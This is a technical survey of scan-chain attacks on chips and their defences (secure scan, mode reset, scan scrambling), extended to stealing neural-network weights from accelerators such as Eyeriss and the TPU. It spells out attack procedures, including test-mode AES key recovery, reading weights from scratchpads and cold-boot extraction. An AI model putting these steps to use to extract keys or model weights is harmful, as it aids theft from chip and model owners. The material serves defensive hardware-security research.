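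Some parties may have both scan access and a chip with real weights. A test house might run system-level tests on finished products, a repair centre might receive failed devices with the network still installed, and some chips keep their weights in permanent on-chip memory. In-field testing could add more parties. Potluri and Koushanfar report that most semiconductor companies are looking at scan tests for installed chips, to catch defects that make a chip compute wrong answers without signalling an error. This would put working scan circuits alongside real weights, but an attacker would benefit only if the test's responses or controls were accessible from outside.

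Input requirements are another practical limit. The inequalities in the 2021 attack specify which neurons should be active but don't bound the inputs, which may be negative or very large. A camera-based device that accepts only 8-bit pixel values would rule out many of these inputs. The least-squares attack is more realistic in this respect, since its random inputs lie between 0 and 1.

Neither group attacked a real chip. Potluri and Koushanfar say this is partly because researchers have no platform for scan attacks comparable to the boards that several companies sell for practising power analysis.

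### Other networks and larger ones

No later scan attack on a neural network appears to have been published, whether on silicon or on quantised, convolutional or transformer networks. Recent overviews of accelerator security cover the subject only briefly. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues presented *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* at the 2025 VLSI Test Symposium, a conference for test engineers. Their sample of known attacks includes repeated queries, power analysis and fault injection, but none that uses the test port. They add that researchers have paid little attention to the security of TPUs and of chips built for language models.

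Other research has explored more direct ways to steal weights. *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes a hidden circuit that reads weights from on-chip memory and leaks them a few bytes at a time in the device's radio transmissions. It works for any type of network because it does not interact with the arithmetic, but an attacker must first insert it into the chip's design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the configuration interface of NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from NVIDIA. In simulation, the interface passed on 30 of 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. Depending on how a manufacturer builds NVDLA into a larger chip, such a flaw could let software redirect weights held in memory without using scan.

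Quantised networks store weights as small integers, often of 8 bits. Potluri and Aysu left such networks to future work, although Eyeriss itself computes with 16-bit numbers. Rounding makes the readings coarser, but the attacker needs much less precision because each 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values. Suppose a chip multiplies inputs from 0 to 255 by integer weights and divides the sum by 1,000 before rounding. Raising one input from 0 to 255 then moves the output by about a quarter of a unit for each unit of weight, so one pair of readings narrows the weight to a handful of neighbouring values. Repeating the measurement with other inputs held at different levels shifts the point where rounding occurs, which should distinguish most of those values.

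Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, slide one small set of weights across the whole picture. Potluri and Koushanfar list them as an open problem, because nobody has shown that an attacker can activate their neurons one at a time, but they may be easier targets for the least-squares attack. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights and a bias, and sliding it over a 28 × 28 image gives 676 outputs. One random image could therefore supply far more equations than are needed to solve for the first layer's weights.

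Scan attacks take longer on networks with more weights, which matters for transformers, the networks behind language models. With a 97,000-bit chain and a 10 MHz shift clock, two readings per weight would take about half a day for the 2.3 million weights of AlexNet that Eyeriss ran, and more than seven months for a billion weights. These estimates assume that each reading yields one useful number, but the same chain in Eyeriss would also carry 4,032 partial sums. If an attacker could identify and use all of them, a billion weights would take about 250,000 readings, or about 40 minutes of scanning plus the chip's computing time.

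## Secure scan: keeping the secret out of test mode

A scan attack needs a working scan chain on a chip that is computing with its real secret. In 2005, Yang and colleagues published an attack on AES and, in the same paper, a defence called secure scan, which prevents the scan chain from working while the chip is using its real secret.

The design is possible because a cipher chip's secrecy depends only on its real key, and the chip can be tested without that key. A test has to exercise the S-boxes, the XOR gates and the control logic. These circuits carry out a published algorithm and work the same way with any key, so a made-up key exposes their defects as well as the real one would.

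### Two modes and a one-way switch

Secure scan adds two modes to a chip's functional and test modes. In insecure mode, the chip can switch freely between functional and test mode, but the real key stays in permanent memory, cut off from the cipher circuit. In secure mode, the cipher uses the real key and the chip can run only in functional mode.

A mirror key register sits between the stored key and the cipher. In insecure mode it is part of the scan chain, and the tester can shift any test key into it. Three control signals set the mode. Load_Key connects the stored key, while Enable_Scan_In and Enable_Scan_Out open the scan chain's input and output.

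| | Insecure mode | Secure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Load_Key | off | on |
| Enable_Scan_In, Enable_Scan_Out | on | off |
| Key that the cipher uses | test data | the real key |
| What the chip can do | functional and test mode | functional mode only |

The chip powers up in insecure mode and can enter secure mode at any time, but it must be powered off to return to insecure mode. Yang and colleagues give a small circuit for this. A flip-flop starts at 0, and a pulse on a dedicated pin sets it to 1. An OR gate feeds the flip-flop's output back to its input, so it then reloads the 1 on every clock pulse. Load_Key takes the flip-flop's value, and the two scan signals take the opposite value. Alternatively, the designer can add a state in which the JTAG controller ignores all further instructions.

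Powering off clears the registers if the chip stays off long enough for its memory cells to lose their contents. The key survives because it is stored in permanent memory or in the wiring.

The switch that brings in the real key can go before or after the mirror key register. If it goes before, the register holds the real key in secure mode. If it goes after, the register keeps its test data, and the real key bypasses it on the way to the cipher. Yang and colleagues point out that putting the switch after the register leaves the scan cells unchanged, so this design fits more easily into standard design tools.

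An attacker who tries the AES attack on such a chip can stop the chip after one round in insecure mode and scan out the round register, but the result depends only on the test key. In secure mode the register holds data computed with the real key, but the scan chain is disabled, and re-enabling it requires a power-off that erases the register. Attacks that stay in insecure mode also fail, because the real key is never present in that mode.

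With secure scan, the designer also doesn't have to decide which flip-flops are sensitive. Some earlier designs put the secret-bearing flip-flops on a special chain that only the manufacturer could use. Yang and colleagues object that on a standalone cipher chip almost every flip-flop may hold something related to the key. Similarly, almost every flip-flop in an accelerator's data path may hold something related to the weights.

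### The overhead in four AES designs

Yang and colleagues added secure scan to four AES circuits, in iterative and pipelined versions, each with and without a key schedule. An iterative circuit has the hardware for one round and uses it ten times, while a pipelined circuit has ten copies of that hardware, so ten blocks of data can be in progress at once. The key schedule derives the round keys from the main key. Without one, the chip reads precomputed round keys from memory.

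| AES circuit | Original area (gates) | Bits mirrored | Added gates | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative, with key schedule | 31,234 | 128 | 412 | 1.32% |
| Iterative, without | 30,854 | 128 | 412 | 1.34% |
| Pipelined, with key schedule | 273,187 | 128 | 412 | 0.15% |
| Pipelined, without | 282,120 | 1,408 | 4,620 | 1.64% |

The last circuit has a higher overhead because it uses all eleven round keys in every clock cycle, and each needs its own 128-bit mirror register. The overhead grows with the number of mirrored bits, at 3.2 to 3.3 gates per bit.

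The added area per bit is about the size of a multiplexer and too small for a flip-flop, which Agrawal and Bushnell count as ten gates. The figures therefore seem to cover only the added switches, for a design that already had a key register to convert. Adding the register as well would take roughly four times as much area per bit. Yang and colleagues call the added delay negligible, and the scan test runs at its usual speed.

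In *A Low-Area Overhead Secure Scan Architecture*, Wang and Wang (2017) keep the key out of test mode without adding gates for each key bit. The key register in their AES chip already has a multiplexer in front of each flip-flop, and one setting of the multiplexers' two shared control lines loads the secret key. They add gates that change this setting to another whenever the chip is in test mode. Because all 128 multiplexers share the control lines, a register of any length would need the same number of added gates. The scheme also resets the chip at each change of mode, which replaces the one-way switch. Wang and Wang put the total at three gates and a flip-flop, although the circuits they describe contain four gates. Either way, withholding a secret can take very little extra hardware if the chip already has a control signal that determines when the secret loads.

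### Where secure scan is weak

The whole defence depends on a few control signals. If an attacker can force them to the wrong value, for instance by disturbing the chip's power supply at the right moment, the scan chain becomes accessible while the real key is in use. Yang and colleagues suggest placing several buffers in a row at each end of the chain, all of which would have to fail together. If each failed independently once in a thousand attempts, three would fail together once in a billion.

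Independence is hard to guarantee, however. If one flip-flop drives all the buffers, a single fault that clears it opens them all and disconnects the real key at the same moment. If the key switch comes before the mirror key register, the register still holds the real key after this fault, and one scan-out reveals it. Placing the switch after the register is safer and also easier to build. The attacker then gets only one intermediate result and would need a successful fault for each of the several hundred encryptions in the AES attack.

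The chip cannot be tested while in use, because scan works only after a power-off. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Securing Cryptographic Chips against Scan-Based Attacks in Wireless Sensor Network Applications*, list this as the design's main limitation. A repair engineer can still test a returned device with the test key, but a fault that appears only under load, or only with the real key, may no longer be detectable after the power-off.

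The path from the stored key to the cipher needs a separate test because it carries data only in secure mode. Yang and colleagues propose encrypting a known input in secure mode and comparing the result with the expected one. A wrong key bit scrambles the whole output, so the test readily detects any error. But a wire stuck at 0 causes no error when its key bit is 0, so testing with one temporary key catches only about half the stuck-at faults on those wires. A second test with every key bit inverted catches the rest.

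Wang and colleagues also object that designs which isolate the key leave faults in the round-key generator undetected. The objection seems too strong for a chip with a mirror key register, because test keys shifted into that register feed the same generator.

### The cost of mirroring weights

The TPU, which Google put into its data centres in 2015, is a useful test case because *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives its dimensions. Its core is a 256 × 256 array of multiply-and-add units that work on 8-bit weights.

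The TPU's array is systolic, meaning data move from unit to unit in a steady rhythm. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) explains that such a chip first loads one weight into each unit, then streams the inputs past the weights. The weights stay in place for the whole batch, which takes about 700 clock cycles for 200 inputs.

If the weight registers were in the scan chain, an attacker could stop the clock at any point in the batch and shift out 65,536 weights at once, instead of inferring them from activations. The networks Google ran on the chip had between 5 and 100 million weights, so the largest would take about 1,500 readings. At 10 MHz, shifting out the weight registers alone would take 80 seconds in total.

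Mirroring would put a switch in front of each weight bit. The estimates below multiply the number of bits by the 3.3 gates per bit that Yang and colleagues' results imply. They aren't measurements, and they leave out the wiring a real layout would need to carry the control signal to every unit.

| Where the switches go | Bits | Estimated gates |
|---|---|---|
| Eyeriss, at the 16-bit weight input of each of the 168 units | 2,688 | 8,900 |
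| TPU, at every weight in use in the array | 524,288 | 1.7 million |
| TPU, including the next set of weights | 1,048,576 | 3.5 million |
| TPU, at the path that feeds weights into the array | 2,048 | 6,800 |

The third row is there because the TPU holds two sets of weights in its array, so that the next set can load while the current one is in use.

The 1.7 million gates come to 26 per unit. Each unit needs at least 40 flip-flops to hold two weights, an input and a running total of at least 16 bits. At ten gates each, the flip-flops take at least 400 gates, not counting the multiplier and adder. Mirroring one set of weights therefore adds less than 7% to the array, and mirroring both adds less than 14%.

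The last row shows that most of this overhead is avoidable. The array takes 256 clock cycles to load a set of 65,536 weights, so they enter through a path 256 bytes wide. Switches on that path would keep real weights out of the whole array with 1/256 of the overhead. Mirroring at each unit makes sense for a key that goes straight from permanent memory to the cipher, but weights stream in through a few narrow paths, where controlling them takes less hardware.

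Mirroring also protects the secret less than secure scan's other rule, which disables the scan chain whenever the secret is in use. If scan worked while an accelerator was using real weights, an attacker could read the partial sums and activations and compute the weights from them, even if scan couldn't reach any weight register. An accelerator can adopt the same rule and never use real weights while scan is enabled. Testers don't need a special register for made-up weights, because the array accepts whatever weights they load.

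### Enforcing the rule on an accelerator

One signal is enough to withhold the key on a cipher chip because the key is always in the same place, but an accelerator's weights come from outside the chip. On the TPU, according to Jouppi and colleagues, driver software on the host computer writes the weights into a separate memory, and the chip fetches them from there. Nothing in the hardware distinguishes a valuable network from a test pattern.

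An attacker could exploit this by never triggering secure mode. The driver would then load the real network in insecure mode, with scan available. The driver could refuse to load the weights until the chip reported that it was in secure mode, but an attacker who controls the host could change the driver.

The designer could instead disconnect the weight memory in insecure mode. The tester would then supply weights through the scan chain, and a separate check in secure mode would have to cover the memory interface. This check is weaker for an accelerator than for a cipher, because a stuck wire that changes the lowest bit of many weights may leave an image classifier's answers unchanged. Testers would have to compare the raw sums for chosen weights and inputs.

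Encryption is another way to enforce the rule. The network's owner stores the weights in encrypted form, and the accelerator decrypts them as they arrive. Secure scan was designed to protect a small, fixed secret, and the decryption key is one. In insecure mode, the chip decrypts with whatever test key is in the mirror key register, so the real weights turn into random numbers. The tester can encrypt a test network with the test key and exercise the memory interface, the decryption circuit and the array together. Since only the 128-bit key needs mirroring, the switches take about 412 gates however many weights the network has.

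### The price of encrypted weights

The 412 gates don't include the decryption circuit, which has to keep up with the memory. The TPU reads weights at up to 34 gigabytes per second. Jouppi and colleagues found that memory speed already limited four of their six test networks, so a decryption circuit slower than the memory would slow those networks further.

The AES circuits that Yang and colleagues measured give a rough idea of the size of the decryption hardware. They encrypt, but in counter mode, a standard way of using AES, the same circuit also decrypts, because the chip encrypts a running count and XORs the result with the stored data. A pipelined circuit handles 16 bytes per clock cycle, or 11.2 gigabytes per second if it can run at the TPU's 700 MHz. Matching the memory's bandwidth takes just over three of these circuits. Four would need 1.1 million gates, over 150 times the estimate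 for the switches on the array's input path.

On Eyeriss, one iterative AES circuit of 31,234 gates would take more than three times as much circuitry as mirroring the weight inputs of all 168 units. It would process 16 bytes every ten cycles, so at an assumed clock rate of 200 MHz, it would decrypt the 2.3 million AlexNet weights that Eyeriss used in about 14 milliseconds.

Withholding a decryption key is therefore the form of secure scan that adds less hardware only if the chip already decrypts its weights. On other chips, the designer has to justify the decryption circuit by its other benefits. The main one is that it stops a thief from copying the weights directly out of external memory, an attack that needs no scan access and that neither mirroring nor a closed scan chain prevents.

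The size of the AES circuit depends on memory speed, not on the number of multipliers. Jouppi and colleagues considered giving the TPU the faster memory of a contemporary graphics processor, which delivered 160 gigabytes per second. Matching that speed would take 15 pipelined AES circuits, or about 4 million gates. At a terabyte per second and the same clock rate, it would take 90 circuits and about 25 million gates. With four transistors per gate, that is about 100 million transistors, a small share of the tens of billions on a large current accelerator. Energy use may matter more, since every 16 bytes of weights would need ten rounds of AES.

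### What encryption leaves exposed

A chip that stores its weights encrypted still needs the one-way switch. Once the chip has decrypted the weights, they sit unencrypted in its buffers and arithmetic units. If an attacker could run the network and then enter test mode with the registers intact, they could read out those weights even if the chip withheld the key in test mode.

Intermediate results can also reveal the weights. Anyone who can watch Eyeriss's external memory would see each layer's inputs and outputs without using the scan chain. Jiang and colleagues used the same kind of data to solve for whole layers. Eyeriss would therefore have to encrypt its layer outputs too. The TPU is less exposed because it normally keeps intermediate results in a 24-mebibyte buffer on the chip.

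In counter mode, flipping a bit of the stored data flips the same bit of the decrypted weight, so an attacker who can write to the external memory can make controlled changes without knowing the key. For example, flipping the bit worth 32 in an 8-bit weight raises the weight by 32 if the bit was 0 and lowers it by 32 if the bit was 1. With a positive input, the neuron's sum moves in the same direction, and if that change reaches the network's output, the attacker learns the bit. Repeating this for the other bits gives the whole weight. To prevent this, the chip has to store a cryptographic checksum with each block of weights and reject any block that fails the check, which requires additional memory traffic and logic.

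## Mode reset: clearing the chip before a test

Mode reset clears a chip's registers every time the chip enters test mode, so the scan chain works normally but contains nothing that depends on the key. Unlike secure scan, mode reset needs no power-off to erase what the chip computed with its real key.

The defence is slightly older than the published attacks. STMicroelectronics, which makes smartcard chips, filed for a French patent on it in January 2004, nine months before Yang and colleagues presented their attack on DES. In the later US patent, *Integrated circuit comprising a test mode secured by initialization*, Bancel and Hély (2007) warn that a thief could interrupt a chip while it loads secret data and read the registers through the test circuits. Hély, Bancel and colleagues (2005) presented the idea at the European Test Symposium in *Test Control for Secure Scan Designs*. According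 to NYU Abu Dhabi, the defence is now widely used.

### The reset and its check

The defence adds a state to the test controller, the circuit behind the JTAG port. A second 2005 paper by the group, *Scan Design and Secure Chips*, and the patent describe the sequence:

1. The tester proves to the controller that they have permission to test the chip.
2. The controller resets the cipher circuit's registers.
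3. A checking circuit compares the registers' outputs with the values they should hold after a reset.
4. If they match, the controller enables the scan chain. If not, the chip stays out of test mode.

An attacker who stops AES after one round and then asks for test mode reads the same reset values whatever the input was. Stealing the test engineer's password doesn't help the attacker, because the reset happens after the password check. The third step protects against a failed reset, for example if someone has cut the wire that carries the reset signal.

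The chip also resets when it leaves test mode. Without this reset, an attacker could shift chosen values into the registers and the chip would keep running with them. Bancel and Hély give the example of switching off a security sensor by overwriting the register that controls it.

### Probing past the controller

The reset protects only against attackers who use the test controller. An attacker with laboratory equipment can open the chip, place one probe on the scan-enable wire and another on the scan output, and shift the registers out while the chip is still in functional mode. The controller receives no request for test mode, so it doesn't trigger a reset. Hély and colleagues considered this attack more realistic than forcing the register that records a successful password check. An attacker would first have to find that register among thousands of others, and it usually has redundant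 copies.

They therefore added checkers to the scan-enable signal. This signal should always be 0 in functional mode, and one checker detects a 1 at its source. The signal reaches the flip-flops through a branching tree of buffers, and a probe placed after a buffer can change one branch without affecting the source, so other checkers compare the branches with each other. Any mismatch, or any 1 in functional mode, resets the chip.

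Spy flip-flops do the same job inside the scan chain. In functional mode a spy's input is fixed, so it always holds the same value, say 0. It can hold a 1 only if the chain has shifted, so a 1 in functional mode triggers an alarm.

Di Natale, Doulcier and colleagues (2007), in *Test and Security*, give the cost of both on a DES circuit with 198 flip-flops:

| Protection | Added area | Added test time | Added power |
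|---|---|---|---|
| Scan-enable checkers on 8 branches | 0.3% | 1% | 0% |
| Six spy flip-flops | 1.8% | 5% | 0% |

The checkers are cheaper than spy flip-flops but harder to add to a design, because the buffer tree doesn't exist until layout software has placed the flip-flops. Designers can write spy flip-flops into the original circuit description.

Eight branches may also be too few. Each final buffer in this design drives at most six flip-flops, so the tree needs at least 33 final buffers. If the checkers watched only points higher up the tree, a probe on a final buffer could shift six cells unnoticed. Six bits may be enough for an attack, since the one by Ege and colleagues sometimes needed only one visible bit that depended on the key.

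### The cost of the reset

The reset should add little hardware, because most control registers already have a reset input. Checking 128 register bits against known values takes about 127 two-input gates, or 0.4% of the smallest AES circuit in Yang and colleagues' study. The reset happens once at the start of a test session, and Hély, Rosenfeld and Karri call the delay negligible in *Security Challenges During VLSI Test*.

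Mode reset interferes with debugging more than with testing. Ordinary tests still work because they load their own patterns, but an engineer who stops a misbehaving chip to read its registers finds only reset values, so the defence removes one of the most useful features of scan.

### Staying in test mode

In July 2013, *Scan attack in presence of mode-reset countermeasure* reported that an attacker could avoid the reset by staying in test mode. Researchers at NYU Abu Dhabi and their colleagues published a detailed attack of this kind on AES the same year.

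The attacker shifts an input into the round register through the scan chain, uses one capture to run a round of AES, and shifts the result out. Wang and Wang add that the attacker resets the chip's round counter each time, so that every capture runs the first round, including the initial XOR with the secret key.

The difficulty is knowing what to shift in. In test mode the boundary scan cells cut the cipher off from the chip's input pins, so the attacker can't simply send a chosen input. Nor does the attacker know which scan cell feeds which input bit. Most of the attack consists of finding this out:

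1. **Columns.** The attacker loads all zeros and records the result, then repeats this with a single 1 in each of the 128 cells in turn. Each 1 changes bits in only one column of the output. Cells whose changes overlap belong together, which gives four groups of 32. This takes 129 patterns.
2. **Bytes.** The attacker takes two cells from a group and checks whether flipping the first has the same effect when the second holds 0 and when it holds 1. If the effect is the same, the cells belong to different bytes, because after the S-box the round only moves and XORs data. If it differs, they share a byte and so an S-box. This takes 141 patterns.
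3. **Byte order.** MixColumn copies a change in one byte to two output bytes, which therefore always contain the same number of flipped bits. After enough trials only one pair of bytes fits. This takes 104 patterns.
4. **The key.** The attacker returns to the eight single-bit flips recorded for each byte in the first step and counts the output bits that each one changed. Together, the eight sets of counts identify the key byte, even though the order of the bits within the byte is still unknown. No new patterns are needed.

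The second and fourth steps are easy to check for a key byte of 0. If the rest of the input byte is 0, flipping its last bit changes the S-box output from 99 to 124, an XOR difference of 31. If the bit worth 2 is already 1, the same flip changes the output from 119 to 123, a difference of 12. The effect of flipping the last bit therefore depends on the bit worth 2, which shows that their cells share a byte. In the fourth step, the difference of 31 flips five bits in each of three output bytes and two bits in the other. Flipping the bit worth 2 instead of the last bit changes two bits in each of three bytes and four in the other. Other key bytes give other combinations.

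The researchers report 375 patterns in total, although their terms add up to 374. Shifting them through a 128-cell chain at 10 MHz takes about 5 milliseconds. The third step leaves four possible rotations of the bytes in each column, and the order of the four columns is unknown, so 4^4 × 24 = 6,144 keys (about 2^12.6) remain possible, few enough to try them all.

Real chains also contain other flip-flops. An attacker can easily discard those that don't affect the round's output and work out the role of the rest from their effects. *Scan Chain Based Attacks and Countermeasures* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) also lists a test-mode-only attack that doesn't reconstruct the order of the cells. Much like Nara's attack, it searches the scanned data for the pattern that a guessed key would produce.

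Scan compression hinders the attack because flipping one input bit may flip several cells, and designers can strengthen that effect by swapping the decompressor's outputs. In 2014 the New York researchers found a partial way around compression using the boundary scan chain, which has a separate path. One version loads the inputs through this chain, avoiding the decompressor. The other attacks the last round and collects the results through the chain, avoiding the compactor. Each recovered the key in under a minute.

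### The real key has to be present

Da Silva, Flottes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Scan chain encryption for the test, diagnosis and debug of secure circuits* that the attack assumes the chip uses its real key in test mode. A chip with secure scan uses a test key in that mode, so an attacker who ran all 374 patterns would recover only the test key they had loaded.

The attack therefore threatens chips that have mode reset but no separate test key. It works on these chips if the key is wired into the circuit or the chip reloads it automatically after every reset. If the reset clears the key register and the chip reloads the key only when functional mode starts, no real key is present during a test.

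Mode reset and secure scan fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. Mode reset erases results the chip has already computed with the key, and secure scan prevents the chip from computing new ones during a test. Wang and Wang's low-cost design, described in the previous section, does both.

### Corrupting the input

The New York researchers also proposed a defence against their own attack. The defence targets the scan input, which earlier defences didn't cover because earlier attacks didn't use it.

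The chip XORs each incoming test bit with a bit from a linear feedback shift register, a short register that generates a long pseudo-random sequence. This flips about half of the bits, so the attacker can no longer change one chosen cell at a time, and the sorting into columns and bytes fails. A manufacturer that knows the sequence can adjust its test patterns to compensate.

The circuit needs one XOR gate and a register of m bits. With m = 32 and ten gates per flip-flop, that is a little over 320 gates, or about 1% of the small AES circuit. The added logic is at the entrance to the scan chain, so it doesn't slow the cipher down.

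The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to apply the same test pattern 2^m − 1 times to work out the register's structure, or about 4.3 billion times for a 32-bit register. This looks far too high. Testers commonly check a scan chain with a flush test, which shifts bits all the way through without a capture. If the attacker shifts in zeros, the output is the pseudo-random sequence itself. The standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm can reconstruct an m-bit linear feedback register from 2m consecutive output bits, so 64 bits are enough for a 32-bit register. The attacker can then predict every later flip and cancel it.

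An optional second layer makes this harder. A counter tracks consecutive shifts, and once they exceed a limit, a second register adds further corruption. The design also prevents an attacker from restarting the counter by lowering scan enable between clock pulses without a real capture. The limit is hard to choose, because an ordinary test needs as many consecutive shifts as the chain has cells, and a complete flush test needs twice as many. On a 128-cell chain, a limit that allows the flush test also lets the attacker see 128 bits of the sequence, enough to break a 64-bit register, while a lower limit rules out the flush test.

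### Resetting an accelerator

Resetting the chip when it enters test mode stops Potluri and Aysu's attack on neural networks, because every reading of the activation register returns the same value. It also stops Jiang and colleagues' least-squares attack if the attacker has to switch modes to collect the readings.

The reset has to cover only one small circuit on a cipher chip, but on an accelerator it would have to cover all the registers that hold inputs, weights, partial sums and activations, including the 97,000 bits of Eyeriss's register scratchpads. Designers often leave the reset input off data registers to save area, since the chip overwrites them before use.

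The chip can also clear them through the scan chain, with less overhead. When it enters test mode, it can block the scan output and shift zeros through the whole chain. On Eyeriss this takes about as long as one scan reading, a hundredth of a second. A single gate at the end of the chain could then check that only zeros come out on a second pass. The chip has to finish both passes before it accepts any outside command.

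This clears only the flip-flops. The weights also exist in places that a register reset doesn't touch:

| Where the weights are | After a register reset | What would protect them |
|---|---|---|
| Registers in the array | erased | the reset itself |
| On-chip SRAM buffers | intact | overwriting before scan starts |
| External memory | intact | overwriting, or encrypting the weights and erasing the key |
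| On-chip permanent memory | intact, even without power | blocking reads in test mode |

A mode reset that clears the registers but not the SRAM could leave weights exposed in Eyeriss, where each of the 168 processing elements keeps up to 224 weights in an SRAM scratchpad. An attacker could run the network until the scratchpads held the weights of interest, then switch to test mode. If the scan chain includes the scratchpads' address registers and the registers that receive their output, the attacker can shift in an address, pulse the clock and shift out one weight from every element. Reading all 224 addresses would take about two seconds with a 97,000-bit chain at 10 MHz. The 2.3 million AlexNet weights that Eyeriss used would fill the scratchpads about 62 times, so copying them all would take a little over two minutes of scanning.

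That would be faster and simpler than the published attack, and the attacker wouldn't have to solve any equations. But it assumes that the memories still respond in test mode, and test engineers often disconnect them to keep unpredictable values out of the test responses.

### Clearing the buffers

Overwriting on-chip memory takes very little time. Clearing the TPU's 24-mebibyte buffer at 256 bytes per clock cycle takes 98,304 cycles, or 0.14 milliseconds at 700 MHz. Reading it back to check doubles the time. The buffer normally holds intermediate results, which can also reveal the weights.

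Many chips could clear their SRAM with its self-test engine, since the engine writes to every word. If the engine performs ten operations per word, a run over the TPU's buffer takes about 1.4 milliseconds. Running it at every entry to test mode would both erase and test the buffer, provided nobody can interrupt the run.

The idea of clearing more than registers dates to at least 2008. *Security measures for preventing attacks that use test mechanisms*, a patent application for mobile devices from that year, describes a system that checks how it is starting up. Depending on the result, the system erases a chosen part of its storage and opens or closes an access port.

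External memory takes longer to clear. Overwriting the 100 million weights of the TPU's largest network would take about 3 milliseconds, and an attacker could prevent the overwrite by removing the memory chips or cutting the power before the test begins. If the weights in external memory are encrypted, the chip only has to erase the decryption key.

### Memory that survives a power-off

Secure scan relies on a power-off to clear the chip before a test. But memory loses its contents gradually after the power is cut, and more slowly when cold. A cold-boot attack exploits this by chilling the memory, restarting the machine and copying what is left.

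In *DeepFreeze*, Won, Chatterjee and colleagues (2021) used a cold-boot attack to steal neural networks from a Raspberry Pi connected to an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small plug-in accelerator. Intel's software can store the network encrypted, but the Raspberry Pi has to decrypt it in its own memory before sending it to the accelerator. The researchers cooled that memory with a can of air duster and restarted the Raspberry Pi from their own storage card, which held a small program that copied the memory before anything overwrote it. They put the cost of the attack at under $10.

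They recovered 99.96% of the data at −30 °C, 99% at −20 °C and only 62% at −10 °C. From the coldest copies they reconstructed the full structure of all six networks they tried, and the recovered networks lost at most 0.5% in accuracy. Repeating the attack and taking a majority vote didn't remove the remaining errors, because mostly the same bits failed each time.

They also simulated the higher error rates of earlier cold-boot studies, which cut accuracy by as much as 70%. Further training on the damaged network's own outputs, without the original training data, brought the accuracy loss below 10%. Even badly corrupted weights can therefore be valuable to a thief.

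The attack targeted the host computer's memory, and nobody has shown that the same method works on an accelerator's buffers or registers. It does show that powering off does not reliably erase weights. A chip that uses secure scan should therefore also clear its registers and buffers when it powers up, before it allows any scan. Intel recommended that the researchers use secure hardware enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, but cheap host computers may not have them.

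Permanent on-chip memory keeps its contents without power, so an attacker doesn't need to cool it. Some experimental accelerators store weights in RRAM, a memory of this kind that can also do part of the arithmetic. *SNNGX* (2024), which proposes encrypting such weights, assumes that an attacker with physical access can read them from a chip that is switched off. A reset can't protect these weights, and erasing them would leave the product unusable. The chip has to block reads in test mode, and only encryption protects against someone who reads the memory cells directly.

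### A test-mode-only attack on weights

An attacker who stays in test mode would need the chip to supply real weights during the test. An accelerator that stores its weights in permanent on-chip memory might do so if that memory can be read while scan is active. The attacker could shift in an address and read the weight from the register that receives it.

Even if the designer left the weight registers out of the scan chain, an attacker could load an input of 1 and a running total of 0, and let the chip multiply and add once. The partial-sum register would then hold the weight.

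Finding the order of the scan cells, which takes up most of the attack on AES, would also be easier. If the weight is 37, an input of 1 gives 37, or 100101 in binary, and an input of 2 gives 74, or 1001010, which is the same pattern shifted one place left. By doubling the input repeatedly, the attacker can follow the bits from cell to cell and learn their order. In AES, the S-box destroys this regularity.

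Weights in external memory would be much harder to reach this way, because fetching a word takes a long exchange between the memory and its controller. Every shift of the scan chain would scramble the controller's registers during that exchange, unless those registers were on a separate chain. On a chip like Eyeriss or the TPU, an attacker would therefore more likely let the network run normally and look for data the reset had failed to clear.

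Chips that undergo scan tests after installation are the most exposed, but clearing the weights for each test would slow them very little. Even the TPU's largest network would take only about 3 milliseconds to reload from external memory, so a chip that tested itself once an hour would lose less than a millionth of its working time to reloading.

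## Output swapping and scrambling: disturbing what the scan chain carries

Mode reset erases the data an attacker wants to read. A designer can instead leave the data in the scan chain and disturb it as it enters or leaves, so that the attacker can't set chosen bits or interpret the ones that appear. Scan compression already does some of this as a side effect.

### How a decompressor hampers an attacker

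The test-mode-only attack on AES sorts scan cells into columns and bytes by flipping one cell at a time. A decompressor makes single flips difficult because it has fewer inputs than outputs. Suppose it has two inputs, a and b, and feeds three chains with a, b, and a XOR b respectively. Flipping a changes the first and third chains, flipping b changes the second and third, and flipping both changes the first and second, so no input change affects just one chain.

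If the unwanted second flip lands in another byte of the same AES column, MixColumn mixes the two changes. The attacker can no longer tell which cells belong to the same byte, and the counts of changed bits no longer identify a single key byte.

Test engineers face the same restriction, since a decompressor can't deliver every pattern they might want. Compression still works because most test patterns need particular values in only a few cells, and the other cells can hold any value.

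An attacker can exploit the same freedom, because the attack on AES depends on only 128 cells and the others can take any value. On a chip with 100,000 scan cells and tenfold compression, the attacker can choose about 10,000 bits per load, far more than the 128 conditions to satisfy. Some input will flip one chosen cell of the round register without changing the other 127, unless the decompressor links their values. A chip with only those 128 cells and the same compression gives the attacker about 13 bits per load, so such an input probably doesn't exist. The accidental protection therefore weakens as chips grow, although the attacker still has to find the right input.

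In *Novel Test-Mode-Only Scan Attack and Countermeasure for Compression-Based Scan Architectures* (2015), Ali, Saeed, Sinanoglu and Karri recovered an AES key within a second from a design with both a decompressor and a compactor. Chips also commonly keep a mode that bypasses compression, because engineers need it to diagnose faults. An attacker who can turn it on has an ordinary scan chain.

### Swapping outputs and cells

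The group at NYU Abu Dhabi identified the conditions under which the attack succeeds despite compression, and developed two defences that prevent them. Output swapping exchanges decompressor outputs so that they feed different chains. Scan-cell swapping exchanges the positions of individual cells.

A small example shows how swapping outputs can help. A decompressor sends input a to chains 1 and 2 and input b to chains 3 and 4. Chains 1 and 2 hold P1 and P2, two cells of one AES byte, and chains 3 and 4 hold Q1 and Q2, two cells of another byte in the same column. The designer then swaps the second and third outputs.

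| Input the attacker flips | Cells that change before the swap | Cells that change after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| a | P1, P2 | P1, Q1 |
| b | Q1, Q2 | P2, Q2 |
| a and b | all four | all four |

Before the swap, the attacker can change byte P without changing Q, but afterwards every change affects both bytes. Exchanging the positions of P2 and Q1 in their chains would have the same effect.

This defence works even if the attacker knows the exact new wiring, because no input changes only one byte. The designer has to know which cells are sensitive and tie them together so that no combination of bits elsewhere in the load can separate them.

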